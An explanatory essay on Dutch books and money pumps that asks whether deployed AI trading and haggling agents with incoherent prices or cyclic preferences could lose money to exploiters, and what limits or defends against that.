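# Can deployed AI agents be systematically exploited through incoherent pricing of gambles?

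## What does it mean to exploit an agent through the prices it puts on gambles?

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at an agent's own prices, that together lose the agent money in every outcome. Philosophers of probability use the idea to test whether someone's degrees of belief are consistent. It now also matters in practice because AI systems trade, bid and bet with real money, and anyone who finds a contradiction in a system's prices might be able to profit from it.

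An "agent" here is an AI system, usually one that runs on a language model, that can place orders, bids or bets with money or its equivalent. Suppose an agent trades contracts on whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting. Each contract pays 1 if a named event happens and 0 otherwise. The agent will pay 0.60 for the contract on a cut and 0.50 for the contract on no cut, so someone who sells it both collects 1.10. Exactly one of the contracts will pay out, so the seller hands back 1.00 and keeps 0.10 whatever the bank decides, without needing a view on interest rates. A sensible forecaster could hold either price alone, but an agent that holds both loses money because they add up to more than 1.

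A probability can naturally be read as a price. If an event has a 60% chance, a contract on it pays 0.60 on average, so buying and selling it at 0.60 are equally attractive. *Dutch Book Arguments*, by the philosopher Alan Hájek, takes as the subject's starting assumption that a person gives an event probability *p* if and only if she values a bet that pays *S* on that event at *pS*. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them, and incoherent otherwise. Probabilities of 0.60 for an event and 0.50 for its opposite are incoherent because they don't add up to 1. A theorem with roots in the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti shows that, for any finite set of bets, prices permit a Dutch book exactly when they are incoherent.

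A money pump exploits inconsistent preferences, much as a Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap to a preferred item. After three swaps, they hold the original item and have lost three fees. In both cases, the exploiter looks for the inconsistency and trades against it. Philosophers usually call the exploiter the bookie, although Hájek remarks that at a racetrack the bookie posts the odds.

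### Sure losses and expected losses

An agent can also lose money just by being wrong. Suppose it prices the cut at 0.60 and no cut at 0.40. These prices are coherent, so nobody can make a Dutch book against them. But a trader who has followed the bank closely, and correctly puts the chance of a cut at 0.30, will sell the agent the contract on a cut. If the bank leaves rates alone, the trader keeps 0.60, and if it cuts them, the trader loses 0.40. The trader gains 0.30 per contract on average, three times what the Dutch book yielded, but may lose on any one occasion.

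Coherent prices do not protect an agent from bettors who know more than it does. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026), which treats the probabilities that models state as prices, gives the extreme case of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster is perfectly coherent, but other bettors would ruin it within days without a Dutch book, a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Hájek points out that even a bettor who knew every outcome in advance could take an agent's money only in the circumstances that actually hold, and so would not have a Dutch book.

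Accurate prices can still be incoherent, but accuracy limits how incoherent they can be. Suppose the true chances are 0.55 and 0.45, and the agent's prices are 0.56 and 0.46. Each price is off by only 0.01, but they sum to 1.02, so an exploiter can lock in a profit of 0.02. The guaranteed loss on the pair cannot exceed 0.02 if both prices are within 0.01 of the true chances. Coherence places no similar limit on how inaccurate prices can be.

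A sure loss can be less serious than a probable one. Hájek points out that losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Sure losses are interesting in practice because the exploiter needs no inside knowledge or better forecasts, and carries no risk once all the bets are in place. Since an agent can also lose money to better forecasters, a losing record in a market is weak evidence of a Dutch book. Identifying one requires checking whether someone on the other side held a combination of trades that made money in every outcome.

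### Why language models might quote conflicting prices

A language model produces text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes ChatGPT's ability to return different answers to the same question to this procedure, called sampling. A parameter called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Setting it to zero makes the software always take the most likely token, which in theory removes the randomness, but answers from the commercial interfaces still vary in practice.

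A stated probability, the number a model gives when asked how likely an event is, is generated text and may not come from any stored set of prices. Andrews and Sarkar note that they measure a property of a model's responses, and that those responses may or may not correspond to anything worth calling its beliefs.

Random variation may matter less than one would expect. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same forecasting questions five times, 95% of the answers were identical every time. Wording had a larger effect. The researchers added short notes from the person making the request, such as that this person had drunk coffee that morning or that a phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes made the model's answers to related questions significantly less coherent. These results come from one model and one kind of question, about stock returns,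 so they may not carry over to other agents. If they do, wording effects would be more useful to an exploiter than random noise, because the conflicts they cause persist and the exploiter may get to choose the wording in a conversation.

A session is one conversation or run of a model, and by default it contains nothing from any other. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. So if a model prices the rate cut at 0.60 in one session and is asked to price its opposite in another, the second session has no record of the first quote to move the answer towards 0.40. Andrews and Sarkar put each of their questions to a separate session for this reason, to mimic a deployed model that answers questions from different users. A human trader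 would remember the first quote or look it up. A developer can give an agent the same advantage by adding a record of its earlier quotes and positions to each request, so whether an agent has such a record depends more on how its developer built it than on the underlying model.

### Four conditions for practical exploitation

None of this yet costs anybody money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several ways in which an incoherent bettor can escape without loss. No clever bookie may be around. The bettor can refuse the bets. The bets may even run in the opposite direction, in which case incoherence brings a sure gain. Philosophers raise these points as objections to the claim that incoherence is irrational, and many of them reply that the Dutch book was only ever meant to bring out a defect in the beliefs. That reply is no help to someone who wants to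 know whether a deployed agent will lose money. For that purpose the objections are the heart of the matter, and turned around they yield a list of what a real exploiter needs:

1. The agent's prices conflict.
2. The agent trades at those prices, on the side the exploiter requires.
3. The exploiter can find all the conflicting prices and reach them.
4. The profit exceeds the costs.

Conflicting stated probabilities don't show whether an agent would trade at them. A model may forecast 0.60 and then decline to pay 0.60, 0.50, or any other price for the gamble. Andrews and Sarkar say that nobody can trade against the predictions they collected, and that their "profits" measure incoherence rather than financial returns.

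Which side of the trade the agent takes matters just as much. In the opening example the agent buys both contracts. Had it sold both at the same prices, it would have taken in 1.10 and paid out 1.00, and the exploiter would have had the sure loss. An agent may also keep a margin, called the half-spread, between its central price and the price at which it will buy or sell. With a half-spread of 0.05, the agent pays 0.55 for one contract and 0.45 for the other, or 1.00 in all, which removes the Dutch book even though the central prices are as incoherent as before.

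Philosophers call it forced betting when an agent has no such defences. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the agent must post odds and accept bets at them, while an opponent chooses the size and direction of each bet. If the opponent also seeks to maximise profit and plays well, incoherent odds bankrupt the agent. Few markets work like this. A program that offers to buy and sell at prices it posts comes closest, but its owner can usually cap the size of a trade or switch it off.

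Incoherent prices can also be hard to find. Some contradictions are visible only to someone who knows a complicated logical relation between the events. Others are spread across different users' sessions or over several hours. An exploiter who sells the first contract at 0.60, then finds that the agent's price for the second has fallen to 0.40, can complete the pair for no gain or keep the first half as an ordinary gamble.

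Costs reduce any remaining profit. In an illustration from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a bettor has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation, so a bookie can sell both bets for $1.02 and is certain to pay out $1. A fee of one cent per bet would eliminate the two-cent profit, even before counting the cost of finding the conflict and of tying up money until the bets settle.

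The evidence on AI agents has to be judged against all four conditions, because it is easy to confuse three findings: that a model states inconsistent numbers, that an agent trades at those numbers, and that the agent loses money to someone who noticed the inconsistency. A laboratory test can establish the first without establishing the other two. An agent is systematically exploited only if all three happen repeatedly.

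### Where agents now quote or accept prices

By late 2026, the question was no longer hypothetical in one respect, because deployed agents could trade with real money. In September, the US brokerage Robinhood opened trading agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models to all of its roughly 29 million customers (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). More than 150,000 customers had already opened accounts for agents through an earlier, more technical tool. The new agents trade from a dedicated account, and customers can limit how much an agent trades at a time and require it to ask before each transaction. The brokerages eToro and Public and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase also let users connect their own agents.

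Most of these agents accept prices that a market has already set, which partly protects them. An agent told to buy $200 of Ford stock pays roughly what everyone else pays, because other sellers will undercut an exploiter who asks for more. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on events such as elections and interest-rate decisions, are closer to the opening example. Public's agents can trade contracts on Kalshi, one of the largest of these markets. But according to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the software first turns the user's request into fixed rules. The user must approve these rules, and the agent cannot trade outside them. The model may therefore never produce a new price that someone could exploit, though a user can still approve bad rules.

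Buying and selling on behalf of users is the least settled of these areas. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced a Wallet that lets agents pay within limits the customer sets. Use is still limited, and agents' competence is uneven. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that when Visa tested 22 shopping agents on buying a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of attempts ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

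Agents that haggle have more freedom to set their own prices. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, without human approval. The agents could agree to whatever price they negotiated, and items such as a broken folding bike have no published market price. Anthropic also ran parallel copies of the market in which a weaker model represented some people. The same broken bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. This gap between two models doesn't show that either model's prices were inconsistent, and nobody could have bought in one copy of the market and sold in the other.

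## How is a guaranteed profit built from incoherent probabilities?

Anyone able to trade between the two copies of Anthropic's market could have made money on the broken bike without knowing anything about bikes. Prices for gambles on different events can conflict in the same way if the events are logically connected. For instance, a half-point cut is a cut, so a contract on a half-point cut should never cost more than a contract on a cut of any size.

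### When a sure profit exists

De Finetti's theorem, published in 1937, states that prices for a finite list of events permit a Dutch book if and only if they are incoherent.

Coherent prices protect an agent from a guaranteed loss. If a single probability distribution fits all the prices, every bet at those prices has an average profit of zero under that distribution, and so does any combination of them. A combination that averages zero can't lose money in every outcome. Philosophers call this half of the result the converse Dutch Book theorem, and Hájek credits it to independent proofs by Kemeny and Lehman in 1955. He complains that people often leave it out. Without it, coherent agents might be just as exposed as incoherent ones, and there would be no reason to prefer coherence.

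The exploiter also has to find the right bets. If an agent prices every combination of the events, its prices can break the rules of probability in only a few ways, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to profit from each. An agent with a negative price for a contract will pay the exploiter to take it, even though the contract can never lose the exploiter money. An agent that prices a certainty at 0.95 will sell for 0.95 a contract that is bound to pay 1. And if two events can't both happen, a contract on "one or the other" should cost the same as the two separate contracts together. If it doesn't, the exploiter buys the cheaper side and sells the more expensive one.

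Real agents price only some of the combinations, so a geometric picture works better for them. The agent's prices form a point with one coordinate per event. Each outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. A probability distribution gives each outcome a weight, so the coherent prices are the weighted averages of the outcome points. For the rate cut and its opposite, the outcomes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the coherent prices lie on the straight line between them, where the two prices add up to 1. The prices in the opening example, 0.60 and 0.50, are off that line because they add up to 1.10.

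If a point lies outside a region of this kind, a flat boundary fits between the two. The slope of the boundary gives the exploiter's stakes, which are how much of each contract to buy or sell to profit in every outcome. If the point lies inside the region, no such boundary exists. A sure loss is therefore possible exactly when no probability distribution fits the prices.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, concludes from the two halves together that an agent whose prices permit no Dutch book cannot fail any other test of coherence on the same prices, and that checking this does not require waiting for the events to happen.

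### The largest guaranteed profit

Andrews and Sarkar compute the best available Dutch book with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves exactly. The exploiter chooses stakes *b* to achieve

*L* = max over *b* of the min over *j* of Σᵢ *b*ᵢ(*M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ), subject to Σᵢ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here *i* labels an event and *j* labels an outcome, where the outcomes are the finest possibilities that the events distinguish. The agent's price for event *i* is *p*ᵢ. The entry *M*ᵢⱼ is 1 if event *i* happens in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The stake *b*ᵢ is the number of contracts on event *i* that the exploiter buys, and is negative when the exploiter sells. One contract on event *i* earns the buyer *M*ᵢⱼ − *p*ᵢ in outcome *j*, and the sum is the exploiter's total profit in that outcome. The minimum is the profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the highest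 worst-case profit that any allowed stakes can achieve. The total size of the stakes needs a cap because an exploiter with a Dutch book could otherwise increase the profit without limit by scaling up every bet.

In the opening example, the best stakes are half a contract sold on the cut and half sold on no cut. These earn 0.05 whether or not the cut happens, so *L* is 0.05 per contract, equivalent to the earlier 0.10 on a full pair.

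Andrews and Sarkar give a less obvious example from a model's forecasts for a stock. They picked it because the answers were unusually incoherent. The forecasts are for *z*, the next day's return divided by the standard deviation of the previous 60 daily returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 that *z* would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add up to only 0.7833.

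At those prices, an exploiter buys a third of a contract on each narrow range and sells a third of a contract on the wide range. The purchases cost 0.2611 and the sale brings in 0.2722. If *z* lands between −1 and 1, one of the narrow contracts pays the exploiter a third, which covers the third owed on the wide contract. If *z* lands anywhere else, no contract pays out. Either way, the exploiter keeps 0.01113, or about $11 for every 1,000 one-dollar contracts.

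The same number measures how far the prices are from being coherent. Raising both narrow prices by 0.01113 and lowering the wide price by 0.01113 makes the narrow prices add up to the wide one. This is the smallest adjustment that works, because the three changes must together close a gap of 0.0334, so at least one price has to move by a third of that or more.

This holds for any set of events. Suppose there are coherent prices that each differ from the agent's by at most *d*. At the coherent prices, every combination of bets breaks even on average. The agent's actual prices are better for the exploiter by at most *d* per contract, so the average profit per contract is at most *d*, and a guaranteed profit can't exceed the average. The exploiter can always guarantee a profit per contract equal to the smallest such *d*. Andrews and Sarkar show this by treating the problem as a game in which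 the exploiter picks stakes and an opponent picks a probability distribution. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter, so suppose the opponent moves first. The exploiter then puts the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from the opponent's probability. The opponent therefore does best by choosing the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible, which gives the nearest coherent prices.

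*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a compact proof of the equivalence and traces it to work by Schervish and colleagues in 2002 and by De Bona and Finger in 2015. The equivalence depends on how the stakes are capped. If the exploiter may trade up to one contract on each event, the guaranteed profit in the stock example is 0.0334, which equals the smallest possible total adjustment to the probabilities rather than the smallest possible maximum adjustment to any one of them. An exploiter would face this kind of limit when an agent caps each trade separately.

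### What the exploiter has to see

The program requires the exploiter to know how the events are related and to see all the prices before betting, both of which take effort. Andrews and Sarkar sort each day's return into four ranges, which gives 4 possible outcomes for one day but 256 for four days. Twenty unrelated yes-or-no events have over a million. Dragonevskiy notes that checking a general set of logically related statements for coherence is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the set grows. Checking only two or three statements at a time does stay fast. A practical exploiter would therefore look for contradictions in pairs and triples, and would miss some that involve more statements. However, adding a contract to the agent's list never lowers *L*.

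Seeing the prices too late can reduce the exploiter's profit more than imperfect logic does. In *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, Kato (2026) analyzes a predictor whose answers for an event and its opposite vary between inputs but add up to 1 on average. A bettor who sees both answers before choosing stakes can expect 0.1875 per contract even if every outcome is the worst possible. That figure drops to 0.0625 if each stake can depend only on the price of its own event, and to zero if the stakes are fixed in advance. So an exploiter who has to commit to one half of a book before seeing the price of the other half may get only a fraction of *L*.

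A good forecasting record for each kind of question does not protect an agent from exploitation. In another of Kato's examples, an agent always prices an event correctly, at 0 or 1, and always prices its opposite at 0.50. The event happens half the time, so both sets of prices match the observed frequencies. But each pair of prices adds up to 0.50 or 1.50 instead of 1, so an exploiter who sees both prices makes 0.50 on every pair.

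The simplest book uses one event that the agent prices twice. Dragonevskiy describes how training could produce such an agent. In the example, the training texts come from two writers with slightly different styles, one who asserts a claim and one who denies it, and style points to the right writer 60% of the time. A model that predicts these texts as well as possible will give the claim a probability of 0.60 when asked in the first writer's style and 0.40 when asked in the second's. An exploiter who asks in both styles can sell the agent a bet on the claim at 0.60, buy the same bet back at 0.40 and keep 0.20. More data would not help, because both answers are correct predictions of the texts. Deployed models are trained further after they learn to predict text, so the argument identifies one possible source of conflicting prices but does not establish how large the conflicts are.

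Andrews advises testing a model within a single role, such as a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers given in different roles ought to agree. This is sensible for judging a model's rationality, but an exploiter has no reason to stick to one role if the same account pays for the bets made in each.

### What a half-spread does

Andrews and Sarkar let the exploiter buy and sell at the same price. With a half-spread *s*, the exploiter pays *p*ᵢ + *s* to buy a contract from the agent and receives *p*ᵢ − *s* for selling one, so every contract costs an extra *s* either way. This effect is deduced from their program and is not one of their results.

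Stakes with a total size of *t* guarantee at most *tL* without the spread, so with it they guarantee at most *tL* − *ts*, or *t*(*L* − *s*). If *L* is larger than *s*, the exploiter bets as much as the cap allows and earns *L* − *s*. Otherwise the best choice is not to bet at all. The guaranteed profit therefore falls from *L* to max(0, *L* − *s*), and a half-spread of at least *L* removes the Dutch book. (The formula assumes that no quote would go below 0 or above 1.)

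In the stock example, with a half-spread of 0.005, the exploiter buys the narrow contracts for 0.4050 and 0.3883 and sells the wide one for 0.8117. The profit is 0.0184 across the three contracts, or about 0.006 per contract, roughly half of what it was without the spread. A half-spread of 0.012 eliminates the profit. An exchange fee paid by the exploiter reduces the profit in the same way, but the agent doesn't receive the money.

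An older theory by the statistician Peter Walley leads to the same result. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (2018) sets out his framework, in which an agent has a highest buying price and a lowest selling price for each gamble. As Dragonevskiy restates Walley's result, such an agent avoids a sure loss exactly when a single coherent set of prices fits between its buying and selling prices on every contract. A half-spread of *L* is just wide enough for the nearest coherent prices to fit.

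Walley's version also covers spreads of different widths. The agent in the stock example could keep its prices for both narrow contracts and add a half-spread of 0.0334 only to the wide one. Walley's coherence condition is stricter than the one used here, so it rules out some prices that an exploiter can't turn into a sure profit. For example, suppose an agent will pay up to 0.30 for each of two contracts that can't both pay out, but only up to 0.50 for a contract that pays if either event happens. Its first two prices commit it to paying up to 0.60 for the same payoff, which violates Walley's condition but doesn't give an exploiter a sure profit.

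A spread protects the agent much less against traders who know more than it does. If the agent's central price for a rate-cut contract is 0.60 and its half-spread is 0.05, a trader who correctly puts the chance of a cut at 0.30 can sell to the agent at 0.55 and still make 0.25 per contract on average.

### Bets spread over time

An agent whose prices are coherent both today and next week can still lose to a Dutch book that combines bets made at both times. Suppose an inflation report comes out a week before the central bank meets. Today the agent thinks low and high inflation are equally likely. It gives a rate cut a 90% chance if inflation is low and a 30% chance if it is high, so it prices a bet on a cut at 0.60.

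An agent that updates by conditioning responds to news by adopting the probability it had already assigned on the supposition that the news was true. Here, it would change its price to 0.90 after a low figure and to 0.30 after a high one. Suppose the agent instead underreacts to a low figure and moves only to 0.70. Next week's price is then equally likely to be 0.70 or 0.30, so it averages 0.50, which is below today's price of 0.60.

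The philosopher David Lewis showed that an agent with any fixed rule for updating other than conditioning is open to a Dutch book. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, set out the construction, which they credit to Paul Teller as well as Lewis, as three trades:

1. Today, the exploiter sells the agent a contract on the cut for 0.60.
2. Today, the exploiter also buys from the agent, for 0.50, a contract that will pay whatever the agent's price for the cut is after the report.
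3. After the report, the exploiter spends that payment on buying a contract on the cut from the agent.

The contract from the third trade cancels the one from the first, and the payment from the second trade covers the cost of the third. The exploiter keeps 0.10 whatever the report shows and whatever the bank does.

Few markets offer a contract on an agent's own future price, but ordinary contracts can replace it in this example. The exploiter sells the contract on the cut for 0.60 and spends 0.20 of that on four tenths of a contract on low inflation, leaving 0.40. If inflation is high, the exploiter buys back the contract on the cut for 0.30 and keeps 0.10. If inflation is low, the payout raises the cash to 0.80, and the exploiter buys back the contract for 0.70, again keeping 0.10.

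An agent can still be exploited when its errors cancel out on average. If its price for a cut moved to 0.70 after a low inflation figure and 0.50 after a high one, its average price next week would be 0.60, the same as today's, and the three trades would earn nothing. But the agent prices "low inflation and a cut" at 0.45 today. Next week it will value that contract at 0.70 if inflation is low and at nothing if it is high, an average of 0.35. The exploiter runs the same trades on that contract and again makes 0.10.

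Reason and colleagues also calculate how much of an agent's wealth such a scheme can take. They require that the agent's wealth always cover the largest possible payments on the contracts it has sold, without counting the contracts it holds. Under that rule, the largest share an exploiter can take for certain is *D*/(1 + *D*). Here *D* is the total variation distance between the agent's current prediction and its expected later prediction, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give any event. For the agent that moves to 0.70 or 0.30, when the only question is whether the bank cuts, *D* is 0.10 and the share is about 9%. Since *D* can't exceed 1, one round can never take more than half of the agent's wealth. If the exploiter could find ten opportunities at 9%, ten rounds would leave the agent with about 39% of its wealth.

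The exploiter has to know in advance how the agent will react to the news. Hájek notes that the usual argument assumes a fixed updating rule that the bookie knows, though a bookie could also choose the right bets by luck. Nobody can test in advance how a human trader will react to a report that doesn't exist yet, but a language model may be easier to predict. Someone with access to the same model and instructions could paste invented reports into fresh sessions and record the prices it gives. These tests would be less reliable if the agent drew on private information or if its answers depended heavily on the wording of the real report.

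Philosophers disagree about whether losing to a book of this kind is a sign of irrationality. One objection, which Hájek traces to Levi and Maher, is that an agent who looks ahead will foresee the scheme and refuse the first trade. Skyrms described a way for the bookie to win anyway, and Maher replied. Christensen objects that a husband and wife can disagree without either being irrational, even though a bookie could make a Dutch book against them jointly, and that an agent's earlier and later selves may be in the same position. The comparison fits the separate sessions of a language model fairly well. But the owner of the account still loses money, as a couple with shared savings would, whether or not anyone was irrational.

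### From stated probabilities to prices

All these constructions start from an agent's prices, which may not match its probabilities. Hájek's examples include bets on claims that nobody could ever verify, and people who value some dollars more than others, such as someone who will accept poor odds to win the last dollar they need for the bus home.

Even an agent that cares only about expected profit may turn incoherent probabilities into coherent prices. Wroński and Godziszewski (2017), in *The Stubborn Non-probabilist*, consider an agent whose degrees of belief in an event and its opposite don't add up to 1. The agent can weigh a possible win by its belief in the event and a possible loss by its belief in the opposite. The two balance when the price equals the belief in the event divided by the sum of both beliefs. With beliefs of 0.60 and 0.50, the prices are 0.545 and 0.455, which add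 up to 1, so the Dutch book from the opening example no longer works.

This rescaling doesn't always produce coherent prices. In one case there are three possible outcomes, and the agent believes each to degree 1/3 and each pair to degree 1/2. Rescaling gives prices of 0.40 for a single outcome and 0.60 for a pair. An exploiter can sell the agent two single outcomes for 0.80, buy the matching pair for 0.60 and keep 0.20. In another case the agent's beliefs include negative numbers and a value of −3 for a certainty, yet the rescaled prices are coherent. The degree of incoherence in an agent's stated probabilities is therefore an unreliable guide to the degree of incoherence in its prices, unless we know how the agent converts one into the other.

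A further assumption is that an agent who finds each bet acceptable will also accept them together, which philosophers call the package principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might take either of two bets that cost two dollars each, but not both, since he could then have to walk home. Placing one bet can also affect the chance of winning another. Hájek imagines being confident that Labour will win an election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates him betting on politics, so betting on Labour makes a bet on her mood worse.

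Like the man at the bus stop, an AI agent with a spending limit may accept the first half of a Dutch book and refuse the second because the first has used up its budget. An agent that handles each offer in a separate session, with no record of its positions, judges every bet as if it were the only one, so it acts on the package principle whether or not the principle is sound.

The usual argument also needs agents to accept any bet that looks fair, but agents can decline bets. An agent has little reason to accept a fair bet, because it expects to gain nothing from it on average. Timing gives it another reason to decline some bets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Rowbottom's observation that the seller of a bet receives money now and may pay later, while the buyer pays now and may receive money later. An agent may therefore be willing to sell a bet but not to buy it at the same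 price, and the exploiter in the opening example needed the agent to buy twice.

Hájek's best-known objection is that prices that permit a sure loss also permit a sure gain, if the agent takes the other side of every bet, while coherent prices permit neither. If the possibility of a sure loss is a reason to be coherent, the possibility of a sure gain seems to be an equally good reason not to be. Hájek repairs the argument by supposing that agents accept bets that look favourable as well as bets that look fair. Coherent agents can then have sure gains too, but only incoherent agents can have sure losses. For example, if a coherent agent values the cut at 0.60 and no cut at 0.40, and someone offers it the two contracts for 0.45 and 0.35, it will buy both and make 0.20 whatever happens.

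For an agent that trades real money, the symmetry between sure gains and sure losses matters less than who chooses whether the agent buys or sells. If its customers trade for their own reasons, its incoherent prices will bring it sure gains about as often as sure losses, but an exploiter will choose only the trades that make the agent lose.

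## How does a money pump work, and do language models have the preferences it needs?

A money pump requires only that an agent prefer some things to others, so unlike a Dutch book, it could work against an agent that never states a probability. The preferences must form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, and each must be strong enough that the agent will pay to act on it.

### A pump with three lotteries

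Suppose an agent compares lotteries by a rule of thumb. If the chances of winning differ by five percentage points or less, it ignores the difference and takes the bigger prize. Otherwise it takes the better chance. There are three lotteries:

- A: a 30% chance of $500
- B: a 35% chance of $450
- C: a 40% chance of $400

The agent prefers A to B and B to C because the chances of winning are close and the preferred gamble has the bigger prize. But it prefers C to A because C's chance of winning is ten points higher. We assume each preference is worth at least a few dollars to the agent.

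The agent starts with A, and the exploiter starts with B and C and charges $1 for each swap:

1. The exploiter gives C and receives A and $1.
2. The exploiter gives B and receives C and $1.
3. The exploiter gives A and receives B and $1.

The agent holds A again and is $3 poorer. The exploiter has B and C back and can repeat the trades, so ten rounds cost the agent $30.

The exploiter's profit is certain only once the agent completes the loop. On average, A pays $150, B pays $157.50 and C pays $160. In the first swap, the exploiter gives up C for A and a dollar, an average loss of $9. If the agent stops there, the exploiter is left with that expected loss. On average, the second swap recovers $3.50 and the third $8.50, which leaves the $3 profit.

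The money pump goes back to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited it to Norman Dalkey. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, retells their story of a dean who takes a $20 bribe each time a new professor swaps one job contract for another, until the professor has the original contract back and has lost $60. Gustafsson uses money pumps to argue that certain preferences are irrational, and does not defend them as practical ways of making money. Whether an agent's defence makes circular preferences rational is therefore a separate question from whether it prevents the agent from losing money.

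### Looking ahead, sticking to a plan and refusing to pay

An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backwards from the last one. If it held B, it would pay to get A. So if it accepts the second offer, it will end up with A and $3 less, but if it refuses, it will keep C and have only $1 less. It prefers C, so it would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between keeping A and getting C for $1, and the agent accepts. With the lotteries above, it gains $9 on average at the exploiter's expense.

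Gustafsson's reply is to charge the fee at the start. In the Upfront Money Pump, which he developed with Wlodek Rabinowicz, the agent holds A and the exploiter offers to go away for $1. If the agent refuses, the exploiter will offer to swap A for B at no charge. If the agent refuses that too, the exploiter will offer to swap A for C, also at no charge. The agent reasons that it would accept C at the end, so the middle offer is a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The opening offer is therefore a choice between B and keeping A for a dollar. It prefers A even at that price, so it pays a dollar to keep what it already had. If adding a penny to any of the options wouldn't change its preferences, a longer version of the scheme costs it more than $1 million.

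This is a good argument about rationality but an impractical way to take money from an agent, because the agent has to know the whole list of offers and believe that the exploiter will make them. The simple loop is the more realistic threat because it works on agents that judge each offer in isolation, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. Agents without a record of their trades have to choose this way.

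Arif Ahmed suggests that an agent should avoid any step that might lead to an outcome it would have rejected if it had seen all the possible outcomes at the start. An agent with this policy refuses to pay the upfront dollar. Gustafsson describes a more elaborate pump that targets such an agent, in which chance determines, before the last offer, which lottery the agent holds. Ahmed also points out that agents with this policy escape the upfront pump even if they are irrational. Gustafsson fairly sets this aside as irrelevant to whether circular preferences are rational, but it matters a great deal to someone whose money the agent is spending.

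Another defence is to adopt a plan, such as refusing every offer and keeping A, and stick to it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all. An agent that follows its plan while preferring to do something else chooses irrationally at that moment. An agent that changes its preferences to fit the plan no longer has cyclic preferences, which concedes the argument. An agent that makes itself unable to depart from the plan has used an option that the original problem didn't contain. An agent that dislikes being pumped for its own sake is worrying about a sunk cost, because by the last offer it can no longer keep A for free.

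None of these replies would help an exploiter. A developer can add a check outside the model that blocks any trade that would return the account to an earlier position with less money. The check needs a record of past trades but no philosophical justification. Gustafsson also notes that people in experiments don't let themselves be pumped repeatedly. Gustafsson thinks that people who revise their preferences to escape a pump have learned the lesson of the argument.

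The agent might also swap A for C if the swap were free but refuse to pay for it. Gustafsson answers that anyone who strictly prefers C to A must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay at least a tiny fee. But that fee may be too small for an exploiter to profit. If the agent would pay at most half a cent to swap, an exploiter who spends a cent on each offer loses money. Tests that make a model pick one of two options can't measure this margin, because the model doesn't start with either option and isn't charged for switching.

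### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Circular preferences are one of several ways to depart from expected-utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. An agent's preferences fit the theory exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
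- Independence: mixing two options with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

The theorem behind these axioms links them to a way of describing preferences. Writers on AI safety have often claimed that an agent that breaks any of the axioms will end up worse off, by its own lights, than it needed to be, and that highly capable agents will therefore satisfy them all. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it isn't about trades or losses. Arguments that are, such as Gustafsson's, rely on further assumptions.

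These arguments are weakest when used to defend completeness. Suppose an agent has to choose between a camera and a bicycle for its owner and has no basis for ranking them. If it were indifferent, attaching a one-dollar loss to either option would make it prefer the other. If it instead has what philosophers call a preferential gap, it still has no preference between the bicycle and the camera with a dollar less. It might then swap the camera for the bicycle, and later give up the bicycle and a dollar to get the camera back, ending up a dollar poorer than it started. But its preferences didn't require it to make either swap, whereas an agent with circular preferences would have had to act against a preference to refuse a swap.

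An agent with gaps in its preferences can protect itself by never accepting anything it considers worse than something it has already given up or turned down. After trading the camera for the bicycle, it refuses the camera minus a dollar and keeps the bicycle.

This policy never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its options. Suppose the policy did make the agent take C when it preferred B, because B was worse than an option A it had turned down earlier. Since C is worse than B and B is worse than A, C is also worse than A. Everything left would then be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead wouldn't have turned A down. An agent can therefore violate completeness, and so fail to maximise expected utility, without that making it open to a money pump. This also weakens the case for the other axioms, because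 Gustafsson's arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness, though the argument against strict circles does not.

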